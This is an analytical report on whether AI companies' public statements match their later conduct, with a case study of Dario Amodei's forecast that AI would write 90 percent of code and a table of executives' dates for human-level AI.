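# AI developers' public statements and their later conduct

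## Kinds of statement and kinds of mismatch

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Their leaders frequently make public forecasts about what the next models will do, promise tests and safeguards, tell legislators which laws they would welcome, and say the risks are under control. Outsiders can check little of this at the time because the companies control the computers the models run on, company staff run most of the tests, and the documents that would settle a question often stay private until a lawsuit or leak reveals them. Legislators, investors and customers therefore have to act on the statements themselves.

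OpenAI made its first announcements in December 2015, so there are now eleven years of statements to compare with later events, and many do not match. This report uses "mismatch" as a neutral word for any gap between a statement and later conduct or events, before judging its cause. Some mismatches may be lies, but a wrong forecast is a different failure from a false account of present facts, and the difference affects whether to believe the speaker's next statement.

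### Five kinds of statement

To judge whether a company kept its word, one first has to know what kind of statement it made. The statements in this table are invented examples to make the definitions clear.

| Kind | Definition | Invented example | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A statement about how things are now | "Our staff read every transcript from our weapons tests." | On the day of the statement, staff read only a sample. |
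| Forecast | A statement about what will happen | "By next summer our model will do a junior accountant's job." | Summer comes and the model cannot do it. |
| Promise | A statement that binds the speaker to do something | "We will publish our safety tests before each release." | A model comes out and the tests do not. |
| Conditional commitment | A promise of the form "if our model can do X, we will do Y first" | "If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, we will secure it against theft before release." | The model can, and the company releases it unsecured. |
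| Policy position | A stated view on what governments should require | "Governments should require outside audits of powerful models." | The company lobbies to strip the audits from a bill. |

Among these kinds of statement, the charge of lying fits reports best, because a report can be false when someone makes it. A forecast can be insincere if the speaker privately expects something else, but one that merely turns out wrong may have been honest and even careful. Someone who gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance should expect about three of them not to happen, so one miss is weak evidence against that person. If someone claims only that a thing "may" happen, no outcome can contradict the claim.

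Promises can go wrong in more ways. A company can break a promise, revise it by openly replacing it before the occasion for keeping it arises, or reinterpret it by reading the same words more narrowly. For instance, a company that had promised to publish its tests before each release might decide that a preview for paying customers is not a release. Reinterpretation is hard to detect from outside because no document changes and nobody announces anything.

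Conditional commitments are the core of what companies call their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Their weak point is the condition, because the company usually designs and runs the test that decides whether its model has a given ability. It can therefore escape the duty by testing badly, testing late or setting the threshold very high. Until a model reaches the threshold, the company has neither kept nor broken the commitment, so its clean record doesn't show what it will do once the safeguard becomes burdensome.

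Policy positions require the most reading before anyone can establish a mismatch. A company that favors audits may sincerely oppose a bill that includes them because it objects to another provision. A fair comparison sets the company's stated position against the objections it filed and the amendments it requested.

Statements often mix these kinds. "We are confident our safeguards will hold" partly reports the speaker's state of mind and partly makes a forecast. If the safeguards fail, the speaker's defenders will choose whichever reading the failure doesn't contradict. It is safer to classify the statement and record its exact words, date and place before looking at what happened next.

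### Why statements and conduct come apart

Suppose a company announces that outside testers will get two weeks with every new model before release, but testers get only three days with the next model before it goes on sale. The mismatch is clear, but it could have any of six causes.

The executives may have already settled on a three-day schedule when they announced that testers would get two weeks, in which case they lied. They may never have asked the release team whether two weeks was feasible, which would make the claim careless but not a lie. They may have made an honest forecasting error, expecting training to finish in March and leaving what looked like ample room, before training ran into May. They may have changed their minds on new evidence, for example because testers of the last three models had found everything important by the second day. Circumstances may have changed, for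 example if the testing firm went out of business. Or the company may have been able to give the testers two weeks but chosen to put something else first because a rival had just announced a launch.

Carelessness deserves more suspicion than it usually gets as a cause of mismatch, because the normal methods of testing cannot support the normal wording of safety claims. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) examines two of those methods, alignment training, which adjusts a model toward the answers people prefer, and red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful behavior so that the developer can train it away. Neither can cover every possible input. The paper compares this to ordinary software, where even a simple program has too many paths to test them all, so any figure for overall reliability is a prediction from a sample. It also cites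 experiments in which fewer than 100 further training examples broke a model's alignment. A company can therefore report accurately that a model passed its tests, but if it says the model is safe, it is claiming more than its staff know, even though the person making the claim may well believe it.

Outsiders can distinguish the causes mainly by checking dates. A conflicting internal schedule that predates the announcement suggests the company knew its statement was false. A study of how quickly testers find problems supports the explanation that new evidence led the company to shorten its tests if the company had the study beforehand, but much less if it commissioned the study afterwards.

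People will argue over the distinction between changed circumstances and a choice of priorities. A company that cuts its tests because a rival is about to launch will tend to describe the rival as a circumstance. This is partly fair, since a company that falls behind may lose its customers, and with them whatever influence it had over how others handle safety. But the rivals were already there when the company made the promise, and a promise to test before release is useful mainly when the company has a reason to rush. A workable rule is to ask whether the speaker could have named the circumstance as a likely one when making the statement. If so, the later departure looks much more like a choice.

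The reason a company broke its commitment matters more for predicting its conduct than for assigning blame. If its testing firm collapsed, it will probably give the next firm the promised two weeks, but a company that put its launch date first has shown how it acts under pressure that will return in a competitive market.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have a theory of when to believe a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants something from the listener. It begins with cheap talk, a statement that is no harder or more expensive to make when it is false than when it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, that does not. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable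 in it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays so much better that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Her statement is cheap talk in both cases, but in the second she can gain by misleading Rayco.

AI companies mostly fall between these extremes, sharing some interests with their listeners but not others. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker in that position can credibly convey a range, but never an exact value. In the paper's model, talk is in one sense more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

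A small invented case shows why. A company knows how close its model is to doing a programmer's whole job, on a scale from 0 to 100, and investors think every value equally likely. The company wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, enough to help it raise money without embarrassing it later. Investors can't rely on an exact figure, because the company would add 10 if they took it at face value and 20 if they subtracted 10. But two vague words can still inform them. Suppose "early" means below 30 and "advanced" means above it. Investors who hear "early" will estimate 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "advanced" will estimate 65. A company whose model is at 20 wants investors to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "early". A company whose model is at exactly 30 is indifferent between the two words. If companies wanted to exaggerate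 by 25 points instead of 10, they would all say "advanced", and the word would carry no information.

Farrell and Rabin concede that ignoring cheap talk altogether is always logically consistent, but they think it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. In practice, people start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" The same approach works for a chief executive's statements. A forecast of rapid progress from someone who is raising money deserves more skepticism than an admission that a test went badly. A reference article, *Cheap Talk* (2018), lists other ways to deal with a biased expert: talking at greater length, asking more experts, or writing a contract.

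Repetition alone adds nothing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted key terms in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that uses of "safe" and related words rose from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024. This is a finding about rhetoric, since a company that neglected safety could use the word just as often.

A company can show that it means what it says through a costly signal, an act or statement that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. The classic model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). One group of workers produces 1 unit of value and another produces 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A level *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker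 would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, and so does not get it. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with the education, and so gets it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the groups in the same way. Education does not raise anyone's output in this example, and is informative only because it costs the less productive workers twice as much.

Spending millions to advertise a concern for safety does not show that a company has one, because a careless company could spend the same money. Giving an independent laboratory full access to a model and the right to publish is stronger evidence, because the results could badly damage the company if the model does not behave as claimed, but would do it little harm otherwise.

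CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023 with a wider definition, covering any statement or action whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm by backing down. A company can send such a signal by tying its own hands with a public commitment, spending money on test facilities at the start, taking on a continuing expense such as verifying its systems, or making an investment that it can partly recoup, for example in models that are easier to interpret. Under this definition, a public promise counts as a costly signal only if somebody would notice a breach and penalize the company for it. Spence notes that people who are prominent in their market can rely on a reputation for reliable signaling, whereas job seekers have to rely on the cost of the signal. AI companies make public statements constantly and will keep making them,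 so they have a reputation to lose, provided someone keeps a record of what they say and do.

An AI developer's actions are seldom clear evidence of its motives. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document describing a model's tests, abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model was too capable at cyberattack for broad release, so it gave access only to selected partners. Forgoing general sales costs more than issuing a warning, and in that respect the decision is better evidence of concern than any essay. But Anthropic was also telling customers and investors that it had built something too powerful to sell. That is valuable publicity, and a company that cared about nothing else might have made the same choice.

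### What a falsehood costs in each channel

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) starts by observing that people usually communicate through several channels, some of which discourage misrepresentation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from settings where nothing discourages lying to settings where lying is impossible. The places where AI companies make their statements fall along this continuum roughly as follows.

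Careless or false claims are easiest to make in interviews, where the speaker improvises, nobody checks the figures, and a vague follow-up sentence can take back half of what came before. They are harder to make in a blog post, because several people usually read the draft, and the post carries a date and can be quoted by rivals and former employees for years. They are harder still in a system card, which contains specific measurements, because the technical staff who made those measurements will see any misstatement. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* prefers precise claims in system cards to off-the-cuff remarks for much this reason. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that in California a system card can also serve as a developer's legally required risk disclosure. The act, reproduced in AGORA's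 *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies large enough to face it.

Sworn testimony and securities filings rank above these. A witness who lies under oath in a federal proceeding risks up to five years in prison, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), the falsehood must be knowing, and an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury. Testimony therefore deters lies better than it deters evasion or carelessness. Liability is broader for the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability Standard for Statements of Opinion* (2015) describes the company's liability for an untrue material fact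 in it as strict, and a buyer of the shares, in the Supreme Court's words as quoted in SEC Actions' *Omnicare*, "need not prove" any intent to deceive, so a careless claim can cost the company as much as a deliberate one. An individual executive may still fear prison more, so which of the two ranks higher depends on whether the company or the executive would be penalized.

The ranking works well for reports but poorly for forecasts. American law protects some forward-looking statements from lawsuits, but the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits that protection to companies that already report to the securities regulator and those speaking for them, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time does not have it. Rose notes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that such companies, unsurprisingly, do not share their projections.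 The channel with the greatest penalties for false statements therefore contains almost nothing about the future, and anyone who wants to know what an AI company expects its models to do in three years has to rely on interviews.

### How far one mismatch should lower trust

A mismatch should usually lower trust in a company somewhat. How much depends on how likely a reliable company would be to produce the same mismatch, compared with an unreliable one. Bayes' rule expresses this comparison as a formula.

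posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In this section, a reliable company is one that keeps its safety promises when keeping them becomes expensive. The prior odds are the odds a listener gives, before the event, that the company is reliable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the company is reliable, divided by the probability of the event if it is not. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

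Suppose a listener thinks there is a 75 percent chance (odds of 3 to 1) that a company is reliable. The company then announces, two months ahead, that it will replace one of its safety promises, and explains why. Reliable companies do this fairly often, since early promises tend to contain mistakes. If the probability of doing this in a given year is 0.20 for a reliable company and 0.30 for an unreliable one, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 2 to 1, so the listener's trust falls from 75 percent to 67 percent.

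If the company instead drops the promise silently, outsiders learn of it only when a model ships without the promised test. An unreliable company might also do this with probability 0.30, but a reliable one would do it with probability of, say, 0.03, through disorganization. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so the posterior odds are 0.3 to 1 and trust falls to 23 percent.

The second result depends heavily on the 0.03. If muddle is so common that even a reliable company drops a promise silently with probability 0.10, the ratio is one third and the listener ends at even odds. But silence is harder to attribute to oversight where California's law applies, because a large developer must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, along with a justification.

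Two silent changes do not automatically justify multiplying the odds by 0.1 twice. If both came from the same rushed launch, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The result also does not carry over to every kind of statement. A company that drops promises may still report its test results accurately, and one whose forecasts run years too early may fully keep its promises, so a listener needs separate odds for each kind.

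If observers always forgive a change that comes with notice and an explanation, unreliable companies will learn to provide both. This resembles the feedback in Spence's job market, where employers learn from each round of hiring and applicants respond to what employers have learned. As unreliable companies adapt, the likelihood ratio for an announced change moves toward 1, so the announcement becomes weaker evidence of reliability and observers have to judge the quality of the reasons.

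### Rates and motives

Campaigners and journalists often gather mismatches into lists. *Artificial Guarantees*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compares what company leaders say with what they do. Some pairs are worth investigating, but the list mixes different kinds of statement. One entry contrasts a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later view that human-level AI will change the world less than people think. Both are forecasts, and changing a forecast doesn't break a promise, though it is fair to ask why it changed.

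The larger problem is that readers can't calculate a failure rate from a list that contains only failures, because it leaves out the total number of promises that came due. Ten broken promises would be a failure rate of 83 percent if twelve had come due and 5 percent if two hundred had, but the list would look the same in both cases. Kept promises, such as a safety report published on schedule, rarely make news. A company that makes many public commitments will also have a longer list of failures than one that makes none, even if it is the more dependable of the two.

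Counting kept promises helps, but it requires care. Conditional commitments count as neither kept nor broken until their condition arises. Easy promises can also inflate the total. A company that publishes forty newsletters on time but drops the one safeguard that would have delayed a product has kept 98 percent of its promises, but that figure doesn't show whether it keeps promises about safeguards. The informative rate is the one among promises that had become burdensome to keep, and there may be only a few of those per company. Case studies have a similar limit, since they can show in detail how a mismatch came about but not how common such mismatches are.

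Motive calls for the same sort of comparison. When a company saves money by loosening a rule, the saving shows that it had a reason to loosen the rule regardless of the evidence, but not that it acted for that reason. Tests and delays are expensive, so dropping even a useless one will usually benefit the company. Suppose that every self-interested loosening saves money or time, and that seven in ten honest ones do too. The likelihood ratio in favor of self-interest is then 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, which raises a listener's probability of self-interest from 50 to 59 percent. That is a reason to look further, at what the staff wrote to one another before the decision and at whether the company ever acts on evidence when doing so hurts its interests.

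A run of changes is stronger evidence. If ten separate revisions all favored the company, multiplying the same ratio together ten times gives about 35 to 1. Ten edits that follow from one decision in one week count as a single revision, however, and one tightening against the company's interests among the ten would greatly lower the odds.

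## The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast in March 2025 with a number and a deadline, and he repeatedly discussed it afterward. Outsiders can therefore check both the forecast and his later reports on how it turned out.

Amodei made the forecast in a public conversation on March 10, 2025, after the host asked about jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

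When Amodei said "we'll be there," he committed himself to a window that closed on September 10, 2025, but "we may be" committed him to almost nothing. He immediately added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He did not forecast that 90 percent of programmers would lose their jobs within six months, although many people heard it that way.

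He did not specify whose code he meant or what counts as writing it. He also gave no probability for this forecast, though in the same conversation he put his confidence in a broader forecast about AI at 70 or 80 percent.

### The deadline and the restatements

If "the code" means the code programmers everywhere produce, which is the most natural reading, the forecast failed badly. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared it at the six-month mark with what large companies had disclosed. Google had put its AI-generated share at more than 25 percent in November 2024, and Microsoft's chief executive had said "maybe 20%, 30%" in April 2025. Both figures were out of date by September and had probably grown, but nobody suggested that they had tripled. For The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, two reporters asked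 Claude, Anthropic's own model, about the forecast. They received a grade of "F (Failed Prediction)" and an estimate that AI wrote 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the companies' figures.

Amodei answered with figures for Anthropic alone. In September 2025 he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was so "on many teams" but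 "not uniformly".

By this point the forecast had become a report about one company, and within two sentences it had narrowed to some of that company's teams. The September version was imprecise in a different way, because it gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Only the top of that range would meet the forecast, but a listener who remembers just the 90 will think the forecast came true.

### Greenblatt's audit

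Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, checked the claim that same October, a little over seven months after the forecast. He charitably read the forecast as being only about Anthropic, but he still had to decide what to count.

He preferred to count merged lines, meaning lines that go into a code base that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. He left out code that models produce during their own training, and probably single-use scripts. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of thing human employees do. On this measure, he estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the code across Anthropic, and he thought a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. He guessed that the share would be closer to 90 percent than to 50 if all code that was at all useful counted, including single-use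 scripts, but he warned that this is hard to measure and isn't what people usually mean.

The 50 percent figure is an estimate that outsiders can't fully reconstruct, because Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He had also predicted that the forecast would fail, which gave him a small stake in the outcome. But the figures Anthropic later published fit his account much better than "absolutely true".

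Greenblatt was more troubled by what Amodei said in October than by the missed forecast. Amodei had called the prediction true when it was probably false in a straightforward sense, and had qualified this only when Benioff pressed him. He never clearly corrected the claim, so journalists repeated it without the qualification. Greenblatt didn't blame them. He pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people believe that AI is advancing fast and that the company's forecasts come true, but its plans for reducing catastrophic risk depend partly on the public trusting what it reports about its models. He feared that Anthropic would be just as reluctant to correct its much larger forecast, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027.

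The October statement seems more likely to have been careless than a lie. If Amodei had the broad measure in mind, with scripts and experiments included, 90 percent may have been roughly right, and Greenblatt thought that somebody who read the whole exchange closely could come away with a nearly correct picture. Greenblatt guessed that, in the September remark, Amodei had a vague sense of the number and expressed it in a way that made it sound impressive. Carelessness is a kinder explanation than lying, but it gives little reason to rely on the next figure Amodei offers in an interview. It also doesn't explain why Amodei kept answering people who had confused lines of code with jobs, when Greenblatt was counting lines and had not made that mistake.

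### How late it was

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said on X that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, also quoted a company spokesperson, who put the company-wide figure between 70 and 90 percent. Cherny is a reliable source on his own work, and on one day he had shipped 27 sets of changes without typing any of them. The spokesperson's estimate is probably more accurate for the company as a whole.

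In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's measured share of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026 was more than 80 percent. A footnote explained that the public estimates of "90% or more" by Anthropic's leaders had included scripts and experimental code, a definition missing from the October interview eight months earlier. The two measures remain easy to confuse. The Decoder, a technology news site, put "over 90" in its headline about the June publication and the 80 percent figure in the article's text.

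The 80 percent figure is conservative, because Anthropic's tools miss some of the lines Claude wrote and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. For example, if Claude were credited with 82 percent of merged lines and another 8 percent were automatic, Claude would have written 82 of every 92 lines that came from either Claude or a person, or 89 percent. If both problems were corrected, Claude's share at Anthropic may have been close to the forecast 90 percent by May.

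The latest figure comes from Anthropic's registration statement. A short machine-written item from a Chinese financial news service, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. The headline of Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), in the French trade press, also gives the 90 percent figure, from the original filing. Anthropic had a strong incentive to look impressive because it was selling shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $56 billion to $63 billion in all. But a false figure in that document could harm the company far more than one in an interview, so the filing is the best evidence available that the 90 percent level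 has been reached.

| What counts as "the code" | AI share in autumn 2025 | When the share reached 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, throwaway scripts included | Probably nearer 90 than 50 percent | Possibly in 2025, though nobody published a measurement |
| Lines merged into Anthropic's codebase | About 50 percent | Probably between May and September 2026 |
| Code across the software industry | Roughly 20 to 30 percent | Not by January 2026 |

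The middle row assumes that "contributions" in the filing means much the same as merged lines. If so, the forecast came true at Anthropic 14 to 18 months after Amodei made it. He had allowed three to six months, so it was eight months to a year late. Greenblatt had guessed 9 to 15 months in total, which may also have been slightly too optimistic. There is no sign that the forecast has come true across the industry. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions in American code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and less in other countries.

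Amodei does deserve some credit. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was in the low single digits. With the share about that low, he forecast 90 percent within half a year. Someone who had forecast 15 percent by the autumn would have been too low by nearly as much as Amodei was too high, and the share has since risen toward his figure.

### What the percentage leaves out

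When Patel asked about the forecast early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said, "That happened, at least at some places". He said he had made the forecast "about eight or nine months ago", though it was more than ten months old. He then called it "a very weak criterion" and listed four successively higher milestones: AI writes all the lines; AI does 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos; AI does all of today's tasks; and demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

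He is right that the criterion is weak, as his own estimates show. In the same interview he guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. At roughly that earlier time, he was saying that Claude wrote 70, 80 or 90 percent of the code.

A reader commenting on the Redwood Research audit explained how both can be true: "The denominator isn't fixed." When code takes less effort to write, people produce more of it, especially tests, plotting tools and scripts they would once have done without. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and a model adds 900 lines of tests, AI writes 90 percent of the code without replacing any of hers.

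Anthropic's figures look much like this. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times an engineer's output in 2024. Some of that fifth is automatically generated code or Claude's own work that the tools missed, so engineers aren't necessarily typing more than before. But Claude's share rose mainly because Claude added so much code. By the third quarter, according to 金融界, the multiple had passed 45. Anthropic had already said the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

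### Scoring the miss

Grades such as "F" or "basically right" throw away most of what a forecast contained. The log score does better. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and returns its logarithm:

score = log₂(probability given to what happened)

With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who was certain of the right outcome scores 0, one who gave it a 50 percent chance scores −1, and one who gave it 25 percent scores −2.

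To use it on Amodei one needs a probability, which he didn't give. Greenblatt supplied one by treating "three to six months" as centered on four and a half. That gives an even chance by the middle of the window and something higher, which he put at about 65 percent, by the end of it. On the merged-lines measure the event did not happen in time, so what counts is the 35 percent left for failure. Compare a skeptic who had given the event 25 percent, an illustrative figure, and so had left 75 percent for failure:

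- Amodei: log₂(0.35) ≈ −1.51
- Skeptic: log₂(0.75) ≈ −0.42
- Difference: log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

Greenblatt estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit", which is about the same. If the forecast had come true, Amodei would have beaten the skeptic by log₂(0.65 / 0.25), or about 1.4 bits.

One bit is a factor of two, so 1.1 bits corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in Bayes' rule. A listener who initially thought the two were equally likely to be the better forecaster should now give the skeptic about a 68 percent chance, which is a modest shift. If Amodei had said he was 90 percent sure, the gap would have been 2.9 bits, and the odds would have moved by a factor of 7.5.

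Forecasters also get the best score on average by giving the probability they really believe. Someone who believes 65 percent and says so can expect to score about −0.93. If the same person says 90 percent to sound bold, the expected score falls to about −1.26, because the heavy loss when the forecast is wrong outweighs the small gain when it is right. This discourages exaggeration only among people who care about their score, and a chief executive may care more about headlines.

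### The forecast of January 2026

Amodei made a bolder forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported him telling an audience that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Six days later, Nolan reported in the same magazine that he had predicted the industry may be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The first version could prove false, but the second hardly could, because it has "may" and "most or all" in place of "would" and "all." Neither sentence quotes him directly, so his exact wording is in doubt. The same distinction was lost in 2025.

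Soon afterwards he told Patel that models would handle coding end to end in "one or two years", roughly double his previous timeframe. He may have had a stricter standard in mind, or he may have been speaking loosely again.

The longer of the two Davos deadlines is seven weeks away, in late January 2027. The evidence so far supports "most" for carrying out the work and weighs against "all". Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Those sessions mostly predate the forecast window, and the models have improved since. On the most open-ended tasks inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months,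 although another copy of Claude judged success. Human staff were still reviewing code and had become the bottleneck.

A later figure is harder to interpret. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered a disclosure that Anthropic made in September. Research and development is broader than software engineering, and leading a piece of work is more than carrying it out, so Claude could lead 26 percent of R&D while doing a much higher share of ordinary engineering tasks. But the figure is hard to reconcile with models doing all of an engineer's job. The forecast will almost certainly fail if Kahn's version of it is right. If Nolan's is right, Amodei will be able to say in February that the forecast came true, at least at some places, and it will be hard to prove him wrong.

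### Whether harsh grading makes forecasts vaguer

Greenblatt worried that his audit would teach executives to stop making specific predictions, and he promised to go out of his way to praise those who made them. The worry is reasonable, because an executive who studied this episode would learn to hedge with "may". Amodei received an "F" for the half of his March 2025 sentence that had a firm date. Nobody graded the half that said "may", although by May 2026 the merged share was only a little above 80 percent and AI was clearly not writing essentially all of the code.

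Amodei continued to make forecasts, and within four months of the worst headlines he gave a new deadline at Davos. The new forecast was harder to check than the old one. People can count lines of code once they agree on which lines to include, but they have no settled way to measure "most" of an engineer's work. Two forecasts by one person can't establish that criticism caused the change. He may just have moved on to the milestone that interested him more.

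Amodei's forecast should be judged more leniently than his later claim that it had come true. Missing by a year is a small error, worth about one bit, when AI's share of the code went from a few percent to 90 percent in a year and a half. Telling an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" when people still wrote half the merged lines is worse, because Amodei could have asked his staff for the number before he spoke. In October 2025, Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the share somewhere more official and to explain precisely what it included. The company more or less did so the following June, though his criticism may or may not have influenced the decision.

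Interviewers can make the next forecast easier to check by asking for details when the executive makes it. An interviewer in Davos could have asked which company and tasks the forecast covered, and how likely it was to come true. An answer such as "by next January, Claude will finish nine in ten of the tasks we assign to engineers at Anthropic without a person editing the code, and I'd say 60 percent" would have taken ten seconds and left much less to argue about after the deadline.

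## Forecasts of human-level AI

Anthropic eventually settled most of the argument over the 90 percent forecast by counting lines of code. No similar count exists for forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people in general. Four executives have predicted dates for this: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

### What they expect to arrive

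The four forecast different things. Altman usually talks about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Futurism quotes OpenAI's definition, a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and Altman's looser phrase, "magic intelligence in the sky". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei writes about "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Hassabis forecasts a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Musk spoke in 2025 of superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", a definition recorded in Jessica Taylor's yearly collection of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*.

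These definitions differ widely. A system that did 60 percent of paid work better than people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet Musk's if even one person could still beat it at a single skill. Altman has lately preferred a vaguer word, "singularity", which refers to a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control.

Where a speaker said something like "in two to three years", the fourth column counts forward from the date of the statement.

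| Speaker | Date | Words or substance | Implied arrival | Target and hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | AGI could "elevate humanity" | — | AGI; "could" |
| Altman | December 2024 | "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" | — | AGI, but "it will matter much less"; "my guess" |
| Altman | 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | By January 2029 | AGI; "probably" |
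| Altman | September 2025 | He would be "very surprised" not to have models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do" | By 2030 | "Extraordinarily capable models" |
| Altman | March 2026 | "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | Already here | AGI; later "a spiritual statement" |
| Altman | July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Already here | Singularity |
| Altman | August 2026 | OpenAI will declare AGI internally | By December 2026 | AGI, as OpenAI judges it; an estimate |
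| Altman | December 6, 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | — | Singularity |
| Amodei | 2025 | "quite likely to get in the next 2-3 years" | 2027 to 2028 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Powerful AI, in four parts |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Powerful AI; conditional |
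| Amodei | September 2026 | Exponential growth is a "warning sign that we need to slow down" | — | None |
| Hassabis | 2025 | "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 | AGI |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | AGI |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All the mind's cognitive abilities |
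| Musk | April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | "My guess" |
| Musk | 2025 | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Smarter than any human at anything |
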